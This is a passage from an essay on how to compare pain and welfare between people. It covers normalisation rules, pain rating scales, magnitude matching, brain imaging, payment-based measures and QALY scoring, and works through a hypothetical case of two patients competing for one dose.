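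Another way to build a cardinal scale, due to the mathematician Franz Alt, is to ask people to compare changes directly, such as whether going from severe to moderate pain is a bigger improvement than going from moderate pain to none. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) shows that under the axioms of certain theorems supporting utilitarianism, Alt's utilities must coincide with those derived from gambles. This could be useful, since it would let economists estimate Alt's utilities from people's choices between gambles. But the paper traces the result to one very strong axiom, and anyone who thinks that caution and intensity differ has a reason to reject it. Rejecting it seems more natural to me, because the two patients above don't seem confused or irrational, though they would answer differently about gambles and the same about changes.

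### Equal variance

Instead of matching people at their extremes, we can match how widely their scores usually spread. The variance rule subtracts each person's mean, μᵢ, and divides by the standard deviation, σᵢ:

zᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The mean doesn't affect the choice, so w is the standard deviation. If Ana's past ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and Ben's have one of 1.5, the dose is worth 3/2 = 1.50 to Ana and 2/1.5 = 1.33 to Ben. The implied k is 1.33, so Ana gets the dose. Applied to the same records, the range rule and the variance rule lead to different choices of patient.

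MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the main defence of the variance rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mostly consider someone who has to weigh moral theories against each other without knowing which is true, but they think their arguments also bear on comparing people. They want each theory or person to have equal influence, and they argue that giving each the same range doesn't achieve this.

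One of their examples is Sophie, who is 99 per cent sure of a version of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 per cent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the two theories are given equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the second as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even though she is almost certain that she should.

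The same thing can happen with people. Suppose two people each face ten equally likely states. The first has five good states, scored 1, and five bad ones, scored 0. The second has one terrible state at 0, one wonderful state at 1 and eight ordinary ones at 0.5. In most everyday choices the second person's score hardly changes, so the first person's preferences usually decide the outcome. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the first person and about 0.22 for the second. Under the variance rule, the distance from worst to best is therefore 2 units for the first person and about 4.5 for the second, which gives the second person's rare extremes more weight.

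MacAskill and colleagues also make "equal say" precise. A person who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the choice, so they measure influence by how far someone's scores are from being all the same. If we treat the scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space, the straight-line distance from that point to the nearest set of equal scores is proportional to the standard deviation. Measuring distance by the largest single gap instead gives the range rule, and adding up the gaps gives a rule based on the average distance from the median. Their second argument, borrowed from voting theory, is based on how much a party gains, by its own judgment, from a tiny increase in its weight. Only the variance rule makes that gain equal for everyone. If we count only how often the extra weight changes the outcome, the argument favors a fourth rule instead. MacAskill and colleagues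 find the assumptions that lead to variance the most natural, but *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by one of their collaborators, concedes that the search for a principled rule in a sense failed.

They also say that Hausman was clearly wrong to call the zero-one rule the only possible one. This criticism is somewhat hasty, because a standard deviation depends on how much weight each state gets, for example based on its likelihood, and a preference ranking contains no such weights. Hausman could reply that the variance rule doesn't compare preference satisfaction alone.

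### Which options to include

All of these statistics depend on which states someone chooses to list. Suppose a nurse discovers that Ben once dislocated his shoulder and rated the pain 8. His range is now 1 to 8, which is as wide as Ana's. His relief falls from 0.50 to 2/7, or 0.29, and the dose goes to Ana, even though nothing about tonight's pain has changed. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow made a similar point in 1951: adding or removing an option that nobody would choose can change which option has the highest total under the zero-one rule.

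The variance rule is less sensitive to one bad night. If Ben's record contains 40 ratings that average 3, adding the 8 raises his standard deviation from 1.5 to only about 1.67. But unlike the range rule, it has the weakness of depending on how often each state appears. If the nurses had asked Ben for more ratings during quiet afternoons, his standard deviation might have been 1.3. His relief would then be 1.54, slightly more than Ana's 1.50, and he would get the dose.

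A rule that tries to avoid these problems by counting only the options actually available can produce ties and cycles. On the ward there are two options, treating Ana and treating Ben. Each patient's score is 1 with the dose and 0 without it, so the rule ends in a tie however much pain either of them is in. Cycles can arise with more people. Suppose Ana ranks three night routines A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and a third patient ranks them C, A, B. In a choice between any two routines, each patient's favourite scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the sum is a majority vote. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. MacAskill and colleagues prove that every statistical rule of this narrow kind can produce such cycles.

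They prefer to scale each person over all the choices that might ever arise, but admit that this is much harder in practice. Changing the statistic doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't make one party a dictator will be sensitive to irrelevant options and open to manipulation by lying. Engineers who add up reward functions learned from different people also have to choose a list of options, even if they don't realise it.

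### People who really feel more

Suppose now that Ana has an unusually sensitive nervous system, and that in every state x she suffers a times as much as Ben does. If Ben's suffering is s(x), hers is a·s(x). The range rule gives her

(a·s(x) − a·min s) / (a·max s − a·min s)

and a cancels, so her scores are identical to Ben's. The same happens when we divide by the standard deviation, which is also a times as large. If a is 3, relieving Ana removes three times as much suffering as relieving Ben, and both rules count the two as equal. This isn't a defect that a better statistic could fix. These rules work without any information about how people compare because they cancel every constant factor between them, and a real difference in sensitivity is a constant factor.

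If Ana and Ben feel the same and Ana just spreads her ratings more widely, cancelling the factor is right. But the ratings would look the same if her pain really varied more, so a rule that uses only ratings can't separate the two cases. Mistakes can be serious. Suppose a third patient, Carl, rates his pain 0 four times out of five and 1 the rest of the time. His range is 1 and his standard deviation is 0.4. If the dose would take him from 1 to 0, his relief is worth 1 under the range rule and 2.5 under the variance rule, which is more than Ana's or Ben's under either rule. Both rules would therefore give him the last dose on the ward, though he reports hardly any pain. Carl might be a stoic who rates agony as 1, but low ratings alone don't justify building that assumption into a program.

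Whether this matters depends on the rule's purpose, and MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three. Someone might normalise because they believe people's ranges or spreads really are equal. They might accept that these differ but treat them as equal out of fairness, so that one person with enormously strong preferences (philosophers call this a "utility monster") doesn't decide everything. Or they might deny that there is any fact about how people compare and use the rule to reach an equitable agreement. The last two are respectable reasons for normalising when dividing up a budget or counting votes. But a total that rests on either of them doesn't measure suffering, and a system that minimises it could leave the most sensitive people in the most pain.

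### Just-noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit that doesn't depend on a list of options. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, work this idea out using an example from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Nobody can tell a cup of coffee with no sugar from the same cup with a single grain in it, or a cup with one grain from a cup with two, and so on. But people can certainly tell no sugar from a great deal of sugar. So a person prefers x to y only if the difference is big enough to notice:

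u(x) − u(y) > δ

The threshold δ is the just-noticeable difference, which psychologists usually set at the smallest change that people detect at least 75 per cent of the time. Using δ as w makes total welfare the sum of uᵢ/δᵢ, so one noticeable step counts the same for everyone. Suppose Ana can detect only differences in pain of at least one point, while Ben can detect half a point. The dose is then worth 3 steps to Ana and 4 to Ben, and k is 2, so Ben gets the dose.

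Argenziano and Gilboa think this matches many ordinary moral judgements. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between the car park and the door, while other drivers don't, which helps explain reserved parking spaces. A rich person who loses $100 loses fewer noticeable steps than a poor person does. They derive the formula from one axiom, Consistency. Under it, society should prefer a change that affects only one person's share of goods if that person prefers it, and should be indifferent if that person can't tell the difference. Ng explains informally that a sum follows because each step one person notices has to count as one step for society, whatever everybody else has, so all steps must count equally and add up. But the axiom assumes that people care only about their own share, so it is less convincing on a ward where Ben's groaning keeps Ana awake.

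Ng had reached the same formula in 1975 from a different axiom, that society should prefer a change if at least half its members do and nobody prefers the reverse. Argenziano and Gilboa object that, with two people, this axiom implies that society should take a cent from someone who doesn't notice and give it to someone who does, which feels like deception. Ng correctly replies that their own formula implies the same thing.

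A more serious worry is that people can notice a difference without minding it. A piano tuner can hear that a string is slightly flat when most people can't, but the piano doesn't necessarily give the tuner more pleasure or distress. If Ben can distinguish twenty levels between no pain and his worst pain and Ana can distinguish ten, the formula counts his worst pain as twice as bad as hers, though he may just pay closer attention. Severe pain might also make small changes harder to notice, in which case relief for people in agony would span fewer noticeable steps and count for less. Argenziano and Gilboa accept that counting steps can give counter-intuitive results. The 75 per cent threshold is also a convention, and moving it to 90 per cent would change k unless everyone's δ grew in the same proportion.

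### A common unit of exchange

If both patients value the same thing, we can also use that thing as the unit. Suppose an extra hour of quiet on the ward relieves 2 points of pain in Ana and 1 in Ben. The dose is then worth 1.5 hours of quiet to Ana and 2 to Ben, so by this rule Ben should have it. Money is the most familiar such unit, and researchers have tried measuring pain with it.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, turn this into a general theory. They describe a unit as a family of changes, φₜ, each of which adds t units of something to the state of the world x. Adding nothing leaves x as it was, and adding 2 units and then 3 is the same as adding 5. The something can be a physical good like quiet, but it can also be abstract, such as a shift of probability from bad outcomes to good ones. A group's utilities are "interpersonally comparable", in their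 sense, if there is one such family for which every person s satisfies

uˢ(φₜ(x)) = uˢ(x) + t

whenever the change is feasible. In words, t more units of the thing always raise everybody's utility by exactly t. This is a demanding condition. Everyone must want more of the thing, and adding the same amount of it to two states must never reverse anyone's preference between them. If an hour of quiet matters a lot to Ana when she is in severe pain and hardly at all after the dose, quiet may fail this test.

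Such a unit doesn't always exist. Caradonna and Raines prove that, given a mild regularity condition, a set of utilities has one exactly when, for every state x,

0 ∉ Aff{∇u¹(x), …, ∇uˢ(x)}

The gradient ∇u lists how fast a person's utility rises as each feature of the world increases, and Aff is the set of all weighted sums of these gradients whose weights add up to 1, including sums with negative weights. Equivalently, the condition requires that from every state, some small change raises everyone's utility at the same rate. If the only thing that could vary on the ward were how the nurses split one bottle of painkiller between Ana and Ben, every change that helped one would hurt the other, and the two patients would have no common unit.

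Caradonna and Raines show that when utilities have a common unit, a planner who uses only the comparisons that unit supports, and who otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions for combining preferences, must maximise the sum of utilities. This answers Arrow's old complaint that he would not object to adding up utilities if somebody told him what he was adding. The result can also reveal sums that don't measure anything. In one of their examples, three households face two possible taxes that raise the same revenue. Adding up the households' losses in money, which have no common unit, favours one tax, while adding up utilities that do have one favours the other.

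But there is often more than one common unit. Suppose that giving each patient an extra heat pad relieves 1 point in Ana and 1 in Ben. Measured in heat pads, the dose is worth 3 to Ana and 2 to Ben, so Ana should have it. Quiet and heat pads are both consistent units, but they favour different patients. Caradonna and Raines find the same thing with gambles over sums of money, where everyone agrees which prize is best and which is worst. If the unit is a small shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, adding up utilities gives the zero-one rule. Other shifts of probability give Harsanyi's weighted sums, with weights that depend on the shift. A unit that moves everyone proportionally further from the worst prize gives a rule named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them. If people's preferences are varied enough, these rules and mixtures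 of them are the only ones with a common unit. This result is a useful reply to critics who call utilities derived from gambles an arbitrary choice, but Caradonna and Raines say that choosing among the rules takes further economic or moral considerations.

They also say that they do not claim to measure what people feel, and their definition shows why. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical preferences, but Ana feels everything twice as strongly, so that her true utility is 2u and his is u. Anything that raises Ben's utility by t would raise Ana's by 2t, so their true utilities have no common unit and count as not comparable. For two people with the same preferences, utilities are comparable only if they differ by at most a constant, which means that every improvement must count equally for both. An hour of quiet would count as one unit for each of them, even if it spared Ana twice as much suffering.

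## Measuring pain in people who differ in sensitivity

A rule that rescales people's numbers cannot show that Ana feels twice as much as Ben, because the rescaling cancels the factor of two. Detecting such a difference requires measuring how strongly each of them feels things. Hospitals mostly ask patients to rate their pain with a number. Psychologists, neuroscientists and economists have looked for better measures.

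### How rating scales work

Most studies of pain use one of three scales. On the numerical rating scale, patients pick a whole number from 0 to 10. On the visual analogue scale, they mark a point on a line that runs from no pain to the worst pain, and the score is the distance from the "no pain" end to the mark. The general labelled magnitude scale is also a line, but it has words at uneven intervals. According to *Sweet Taste Adaptation to Sugars, Sucralose, and Their Blends*, "barely detectable" sits at 1.4 out of 100, "weak" at 5.8, "moderate" at 16, "strong" at 35 and "very strong" at 53. The top of the line, at 100, stands for the strongest sensation of any kind. The psychologist Barry Green and his students spaced the words on the original version to make it what Stevens called a ratio scale, so that a mark at 50 would mean a sensation twice as intense as a mark at 25.

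Djordjevic (2023), in *When, How, and Why Did "Pain" Become Subjective?*, traces the practice of measuring pain by patients' own ratings to the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher. Earlier researchers had assumed that the same amount of nerve irritation causes the same amount of pain, and that the same amount of pain needs the same dose of morphine. They had a unit of pain, the dol, tied to the strength of the stimulus. But Beecher had seen badly wounded soldiers in the Second World War who reported no pain, and his trials showed that a painkiller's effect changed markedly depending on whether the researcher knew which injections were morphine and which were placebo. So he gave up defining pain by its cause. He also refused to define it by behaviour such as crying, and called the refusal to rely on what people say about their pain "a kind of nihilism".

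Beecher gave pain an operational definition, on which the word means nothing more than the procedure for measuring it, in this case the patient's own rating. If we take this literally, nobody can ask whether Ana's pain, which she rates 8, is really worse than Ben's, which he rates 5, because there is nothing to compare except the ratings. But Beecher also held that "pain" refers to an experience that everyone knows from the inside, and a rating can fit an experience well or badly. Djordjevic argues that the definition fails and points out, as Beecher accepted, that patients rating a pain have to separate it from the fear, the racing heart and everything else that comes with it, and that how they do this depends on their idea of what pain is. Ana may count her fear as part of the pain when Ben would leave it out.

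### What "worst pain imaginable" refers to

Suppose that both patients use the 0 to 10 scale exactly as the nurse instructs. Each rating r is then the patient's pain, p, as a share of the worst pain that this patient can imagine, M:

r = 10 × p / M

One of Ben's points is worth a tenth of his M, and one of Ana's is worth a tenth of hers, so

k = M(Ben) / M(Ana)

Giving the dose to Ana is therefore right only if the worst pain Ben can imagine is less than 1.5 times as bad as the worst Ana can imagine. It may well be at least 1.5 times as bad if Ben has passed a kidney stone and Ana has never had anything worse than tonight's pain.

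The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk has argued for decades that scales like these hide real differences between people. Bartoshuk (2000), in *Comparing Sensory Experiences Across Individuals*, begins by observing that the meaning of intensity words depends on what they describe, so strong pain is more intense than strong coffee. An article from the Association for Psychological Science, *Measuring Magnitude*, gives the example of a woman who has just given birth and calls both her pain and her cup of tea "very strong". Listeners know she doesn't mean that the two were equally intense, but they are more likely to assume equal intensity when two people use the same word for the same kind of thing. In *Differences in Our Sensory Worlds* (2005), Bartoshuk, Fast and Snyder say that "strong" does not denote the same intensity to everyone. *Measuring Magnitude* applies this to hospitals: a woman who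 has given birth and rates her pain 4 is probably in more pain than a man who rates his 4, because the top of her scale stands for a more intense pain. This can only be true on average, since some men have also had severe pain, such as from kidney stones.

Bartoshuk's best evidence comes from taste. Some people, whom she calls supertasters, have more of the small structures on the tongue that hold taste buds. They find the chemical PROP extremely bitter, while others find it mildly bitter or can't taste it at all. They also feel more burn from chilli. A scale that stops at "very strong" can't separate these people properly. When 97 people at a lecture rated paper soaked in PROP on Green's scale, which goes higher than "very strong", over half rated it above that level. On a nine-point scale that ended at "very strong", supertasters and some of the milder tasters clustered at the top.

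A badly chosen top for a scale can reverse a difference between people. In one experiment Bartoshuk discusses, researchers told everyone to place the bitterness of a quinine solution at the top end of a 150-millimetre line. People who can taste PROP then seemed to find potassium chloride less bitter than non-tasters did. Her explanation is that both substances are more bitter to tasters, but the difference is greater for quinine, so fixing quinine at the same point for everyone lowered the tasters' other ratings too much. The zero-one rule likewise puts everyone's worst state at the same point, and a 0 to 10 pain scale does so before anyone has applied a rule.

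### Matching pain to a sound

Bartoshuk's remedy is magnitude matching, which Lawrence Marks and J. C. Stevens developed around 1980. People compare the sensation under study with an unrelated one, such as the loudness of a tone. *Measuring Magnitude* describes an experiment in which supertasters and other people rated the sweetness of a cola, and everybody put it slightly above the middle of an ordinary scale. Then they adjusted a tone until it seemed as loud as the cola was sweet. The supertasters set it to 90 decibels and the others to 80. An extra 10 decibels roughly doubles how loud a tone sounds, so Bartoshuk concludes that the cola tasted about twice as sweet to the supertasters.

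The method is easy to apply to pain. *Measuring Pain With a Flash*, also from the Association for Psychological Science, gives the hypothetical example of a patient with fibromyalgia, a painful long-term condition, and a child with a scraped knee who both rate their pain 7. If they were asked to rate it in comparison with a bright light, the patient might still answer 7 but the child might answer 3.

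Suppose Ana and Ben have both had the painkiller before, and each matched the loudness of a tone to their pain before and after the dose. Ana chose 80 decibels when she rated her pain 8 and 70 when she rated it 5. Ben chose 90 decibels when he rated his pain 5 and 80 when he rated it 3. If we set the loudness of a 70-decibel tone at 1, the loudness is 2 at 80 decibels and 4 at 90. The dose therefore relieves 1 unit of pain in Ana and 2 in Ben. Each of Ana's points is worth a third of a unit and each of Ben's is worth 1, so k is 3, and Ben should have the dose.

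But Ben may be slightly deaf. If every tone sounds half as loud to him as it does to Ana, his relief is only 1 of her units, k falls to 1.5, and the choice is a tie. If his hearing is any worse, the dose should go to Ana. Bartoshuk accepts that researchers will probably never find a standard that everybody perceives identically. Her method only requires that the standard doesn't vary systematically with what they are measuring. If hearing has nothing to do with taste, some supertasters and some non-tasters will hear badly, and these differences will roughly cancel in large groups, but not in a comparison of two patients.

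The weaker assumption can also be false, as Bartoshuk found. In 1975 she and a student, Hall, compared how bitter people found PTC, a close relative of PROP, using the saltiness of salt water as the standard. A later experiment with tones seemed to confirm that salt tasted equally intense to everyone. But the tones had been mixed in with the PROP, and its intense bitterness had probably made them sound louder to the people who could taste it. When the researchers presented PROP last, salt also tasted stronger to supertasters, so using it as the standard can understate how much people differ. Pain comparisons could have a similar problem. If fibromyalgia makes people react more strongly to everything, the light will look brighter to them too, and matching pain to the light will hide part of the difference.

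Green's scale is quicker because it needs no tone or light, but it assumes that the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind is equally intense, on average, for the groups being compared. Bartoshuk found that it gave similar differences between tasters to those she got from matching with tones, and she reasonably takes the agreement as support for both methods' assumptions. But if Ana feels everything twice as intensely as Ben, including sounds and whatever she imagines as the top of the scale, both methods will give them the same score. Magnitude matching removes differences in how people use words and numbers, but it also removes any general difference in sensitivity, as the range and variance rules do.

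In the clinic, the labelled scale's main proven advantage so far is that it leaves patients room to report worse pain. *Measuring Pain With a Flash* summarises a study in which Marlís González-Fernández and colleagues had 80 patients at a pain clinic use both scales. Their pain averaged 6.13 out of 10 on the visual scale and 4.35 on the labelled one. The lower number doesn't mean less pain, since 4.35 falls between "strong" and "very strong", but it leaves more of the scale available if their pain gets worse. Critics of Bartoshuk have replied, in *On Self Reports*, that all methods are flawed in some way and that it is arbitrary to give up adjective scales for that reason. That would be a good answer if the errors were random, but Bartoshuk objects that they work against particular groups, namely the people who feel most.

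### The same heat in different people

People give very different pain ratings to the same stimulus. In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation* (2022), Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues applied heat at 48°C to 101 healthy adolescents and adults in a brain scanner. The participants' pain ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, with an average of 3.92.

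Some of this spread could come from differences in how people use the rating scale. Hoeppli and colleagues grouped their volunteers into classes of low, moderate and high sensitivity, and found no differences between the classes in anxiety, depression or the tendency to dwell on pain. The least sensitive class also needed a larger rise from 43°C before their ratings reliably went up, and the most sensitive class needed a larger drop from 49°C before they rated the heat as less unpleasant. Hoeppli and colleagues take this as evidence that the classes really felt different amounts of pain. The evidence is suggestive, but this test also relied on ratings. Someone who rates every pain near the bottom of the scale would also need a larger rise before their rating changed, and someone already near 10 has little room to rate 49°C as worse than 48°C.

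Hoeppli and colleagues also scanned the volunteers' brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The heat produced activity in many regions, but they found no relationship between the amount of activity and how much pain people reported. A pattern of activity that other researchers had developed as a signature of pain had a correlation of 0.002 with the ratings. A model trained on the study's own data had a correlation of 0.13, which was not significant. The scans did detect small differences in stimulus intensity within the same person, so the result was not simply due to a crude scanner.

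Later work is more encouraging. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined six fMRI datasets covering 1,046 people and found that brain responses correlated with pain sensitivity for laser heat, contact heat and mechanical pain. The study had ten times as many participants as Hoeppli and colleagues' did, so it could detect much weaker correlations, which probably explains part of the disagreement. But a correlation that replicates in a thousand people may still be too weak for a nurse to use in judging which of two patients is in more pain.

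Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp also track changes in one person's pain more reliably than differences in pain between people. *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals* reports that when a person's pain varied from moment to moment, all six brain responses studied varied with it, and this pattern replicated in new volunteers. Differences in pain between people were associated mainly with one response, and that association did not replicate in an independent group.

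Signals from the rest of the body are cheaper to record. Camacho-Navas, Li and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Pain assessment using physiological responses/markers in different types of pain* and describe growing interest and unmet demand. The results so far are mixed. In *Linking Cancer Pain Features and Biosignals for Automatic Pain Assessment*, patients' skin conductance was associated with how much pain they reported, but their heart rate variability was not informative. *Bioengineering Innovations for Personalized Care in Low Back Pain* warns that current sensors do not measure pain directly, and recommends using them alongside patients' reports rather than to check whether patients are telling the truth.

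Researchers would have to calibrate even better sensors against something, usually people's ratings, so the sensors could reproduce errors in those ratings. Suppose the pain Ben rates 5 is as bad as the pain Ana rates 9. A model that perfectly predicts ratings from brain activity will predict a 5 for Ben, understating his pain relative to Ana's. If it predicts a 9 instead, nobody can tell from the model alone whether it has detected pain that his rating understates or made a mistake. The results within individuals are more useful on a ward. If Ben couldn't speak, a signal that tracks his pain could show that it has been getting worse since the morning, though it would not give k.

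### Paying people to feel it again

Economists often measure how much someone dislikes something by finding out what payment they would accept to put up with it. In *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues (2025) used this method to measure pain in three randomised experiments on 330 healthy volunteers in Zurich. They circulated the study as a working paper and published it in *Social Science & Medicine* the same year.

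Each volunteer felt one painful stimulus on the forearm and rated it on the numerical, visual and labelled scales. They then made a series of choices between 10 Swiss francs with no pain and a larger sum with the same pain again. Someone who turned down 12.50, 15 and 17.50 francs but accepted 20 had a price of 10 francs, the extra money it took to accept the pain. The volunteers made these choices twice, once from an ordered list and once in random order. At the end a computer picked one of their choices and carried it out, so anyone who misstated their price risked getting the option they liked less. Lancaster University's press release about the study, *How much does it hurt?*, calls the volunteers' willingness to accept money "theoretical", although one of each volunteer's choices was carried out.

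In the first experiment, 109 people received electric pulses at either 5 or 10 volts. In the second, 115 people felt five seconds of heat at either 48°C or 50°C. In the third, all 106 people felt the 50°C heat, but half had first been treated with an anaesthetic cream and half with a placebo that looked identical. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had received which. Since each person was in only one group, a measure could distinguish the groups only if different people used it in roughly the same way.

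Garagnani and colleagues compared the measures by effect size, which is the difference between two groups relative to the spread within them. An effect size of around 0.5 is conventionally medium, and anything above 1.2 is very large. A negative effect size means that the group that had the stronger stimulus or the placebo scored lower when it should have scored higher.

| Measure | Electric pulses | Heat | Anaesthetic cream |
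|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical scale, 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.57 | −0.49 |
| Visual analogue scale | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| General labelled magnitude scale | 0.18 | 0.45 | −0.52 |
| Money, ordered list | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.84 |
| Money, random order | 1.15 | 1.68 | 1.70 |

The money measure did far better every time. With the cream, the numerical ratings were in the wrong order. Rescaled to 100, they averaged 67 for people who had had the anaesthetic and 56 for people who had had the placebo. Their prices were in the right order, at about 5 francs with the anaesthetic and 21 with the placebo. Garagnani and colleagues suggest that people expected a real anaesthetic to remove the pain completely. About 96 per cent of those who had it thought they had the placebo, and they may have given high ratings because they believed nothing had helped them. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it doesn't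 show why the same belief didn't affect their prices.

The appendix shows that in the electrical experiment, people who gave higher ratings on the numerical scale tended to give lower ones on the labelled scale (a correlation of −0.42), although they were rating the same pain. In the heat experiment the correlation was 0.82. Something may have gone wrong with the labelled scale in the electrical experiment, in which case the 0.18 is weak evidence about Bartoshuk's preferred tool.

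### What equal prices would show

Garagnani and colleagues describe their measure as comparable between people, on the grounds that everyone is familiar with money. Telling groups apart may be all that matters in a drug trial, which compares the averages of two groups, but it doesn't show that two people who ask the same price feel the same pain. A thermometer on the heated plate would have separated the 48°C group from the 50°C group perfectly, yet it gives the same reading for someone in agony as for someone who barely notices. A list of who had which tube would have separated the cream groups just as well. A measure separates groups well when people in the same group get similar scores, which may happen because they feel similar pain or because the measure misses the differences between them.

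Within each group, people asked for similar prices. The reported standard errors imply that prices on the ordered list typically differed from the group average by only about two to five francs. Nobody in the placebo group asked for less than 15 francs, and nobody in the anaesthetic group asked for more than 20. If people feel the same heat as differently as Hoeppli and colleagues believe, a measure of felt pain ought to vary much more than this. Ratings may exaggerate how much people differ, or the volunteers may have asked for what seemed a reasonable fee for a few seconds of heat, however much it hurt. The prices correlated only weakly with the same people's numerical ratings (0.18, 0.32 and −0.15 in the three experiments), and hardly at all with the temperature at which they first felt pain. These correlations don't settle which explanation is right, because ratings and thresholds are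 themselves poor measures of felt pain.

Money brings in a further complication. Suppose people accept a payment when it does them at least as much good as the pain does them harm. For small sums, the lowest payment that person i will accept is then roughly

mᵢ = sᵢ / λᵢ

Here sᵢ is how bad the pain is for that person, and λᵢ is how much good an extra franc does them, which economists call the marginal utility of income. If Ana and Ben both ask for 20 francs, but an extra franc does Ben twice as much good, then his pain is twice as bad as hers. If their pain were equally bad, he would ask for half as much. A program that used prices as its suffering score would therefore tend to undercount the pain of people who need the money more.

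Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, describes economists who use the same relationship in reverse. They assume that some benefit, such as a small increase in the chance of surviving the year, is worth the same to everyone, and infer λ from what people will pay for it. On that assumption, someone who will pay more cares less about the money. A high price can therefore be a sign of severe pain or of a comfortable income, and we can't tell which from the price alone. Hammitt thinks that no objective method can distinguish the two, and that people have to settle such comparisons by judgement.

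Garagnani and colleagues controlled for income and report that it played no role in their results. But their regressions tested whether income helps to predict which group a person was in, and random assignment should make sure that it doesn't. To compare people, we need to know whether a rich person and a poor person in the same pain ask the same price. The correlations between income and price are more direct evidence on this. They were close to zero in the heat and cream experiments and −0.21 in the electrical one, where people with higher incomes asked for slightly less, if anything. This is mildly reassuring, but most of the volunteers were students, and in the heat experiment about 60 per cent of them reported no income. A student's income is a poor guide to how much 20 francs matters to them, and Garagnani and colleagues recommend repeating the work with other people.

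The pain was also brief and moderate. Everyone accepted the largest payment on offer, so no price was above 40 francs. Someone in agony might refuse any sum, leaving no price to add to a total. On a ward, nobody would offer Ana money to go through her pain again, so a nurse would have to ask hypothetical questions, which Garagnani and colleagues say would need validating first. They also say their method targets the wish to avoid pain. As with the cold-water test, that wish may depend on what people are willing to bear as well as on what they feel.

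### Ratings and what people do next

Economists have had much the same argument about happiness surveys. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued against comparing the answers. Garagnani and colleagues summarise the objection as saying that the numbers correspond to no objective measurement and can't be compared between people, so the results are essentially meaningless. Average pain ratings could mislead in the same way. Suppose two patients on one ward both rate their pain 5, and two on another rate theirs 2 and 7. The first ward has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But the ratings don't rule out that the step from 5 to 7 is twice as big as it looks, in which case the 7 should count as a 9 and the second ward's average rises to 5.5.

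Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, found that a single number for how people feel predicts what they do later better than a set of economic and social facts about them. The lower people rate their feelings about a neighbourhood, a partner or a job, the more likely they are to leave, and each step down the scale goes with a similar increase in that likelihood. Low ratings also go with later hospital visits. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people use such scales successfully "even though there is no true scale", and admit that nobody knows how.

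This is good evidence that the numbers mean something. If people used the scale in completely unrelated ways, those who gave low numbers would be no more likely to leave than anyone else. The straight line is also some evidence that the steps on the scale are not very unequal, although the chance of leaving a job is not itself a measure of how bad the job feels.

But the pattern would still appear if individuals differed greatly. If half the population felt twice as much per point as the other half, people with low ratings would still be more likely to leave, on average, and a survey of thousands could show a clear trend even though k for a particular pair was 2 or 0.5. People also differ in how much unhappiness they will put up with before they act, so Ben might stay in a job that Ana would leave, even if he were no happier in it than she was. A hospital that compares average ratings on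 two large wards can reasonably treat every point as equal, unless it has reason to think that patients on one ward use the scale differently. It has much less reason to treat points as equal when it is comparing only Ana and Ben and the right choice depends on whether k is above 1.5.

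## Quality-adjusted life years and the value of relieving pain

Health services have to compare patients' pain whether or not anyone can discover k. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to pay for. NICE compares painkillers with cancer drugs using a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer time in poorer health. To calculate QALYs, NICE has patients describe their condition and uses the general public's judgement of how bad that condition is.

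### From a questionnaire to a total

The description comes from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire developed by the EuroQol Group, a non-profit research foundation. *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, explains the scoring. Patients choose one of five levels for each of mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. For pain, the levels are none, slight, moderate, severe and extreme. The answers make a five-digit code, so 11111 is full health, 11141 is severe pain with no other problem, and 55555 is the worst state the questionnaire can describe.

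A value set turns each code into a weight, on which 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, by subtracting something for every answer below "no problems". The arithmetic is easiest to follow in an older version of the questionnaire with only three levels, which for pain are none, moderate and extreme. In the UK value set for that version, having any problem at all costs 0.081. Moderate pain costs another 0.123 and extreme pain another 0.386, and an extreme answer to any question costs 0.269 on top of that. For someone with no other problem, the weights are therefore:

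Moderate pain: 1 − 0.081 − 0.123 = 0.796

Extreme pain: 1 − 0.081 − 0.386 − 0.269 = 0.264

The last steps are to multiply each weight by the time the person spends in that state, and to add up the results for everyone:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tᵢⱼ

Here qᵢⱼ is the weight of the jth state that person i goes through, and tᵢⱼ is how many years it lasts. Ten years of extreme pain come to 2.64 QALYs and ten years of moderate pain to 7.96, so a treatment that reduced extreme pain to moderate pain for all ten years would add 5.32 QALYs.

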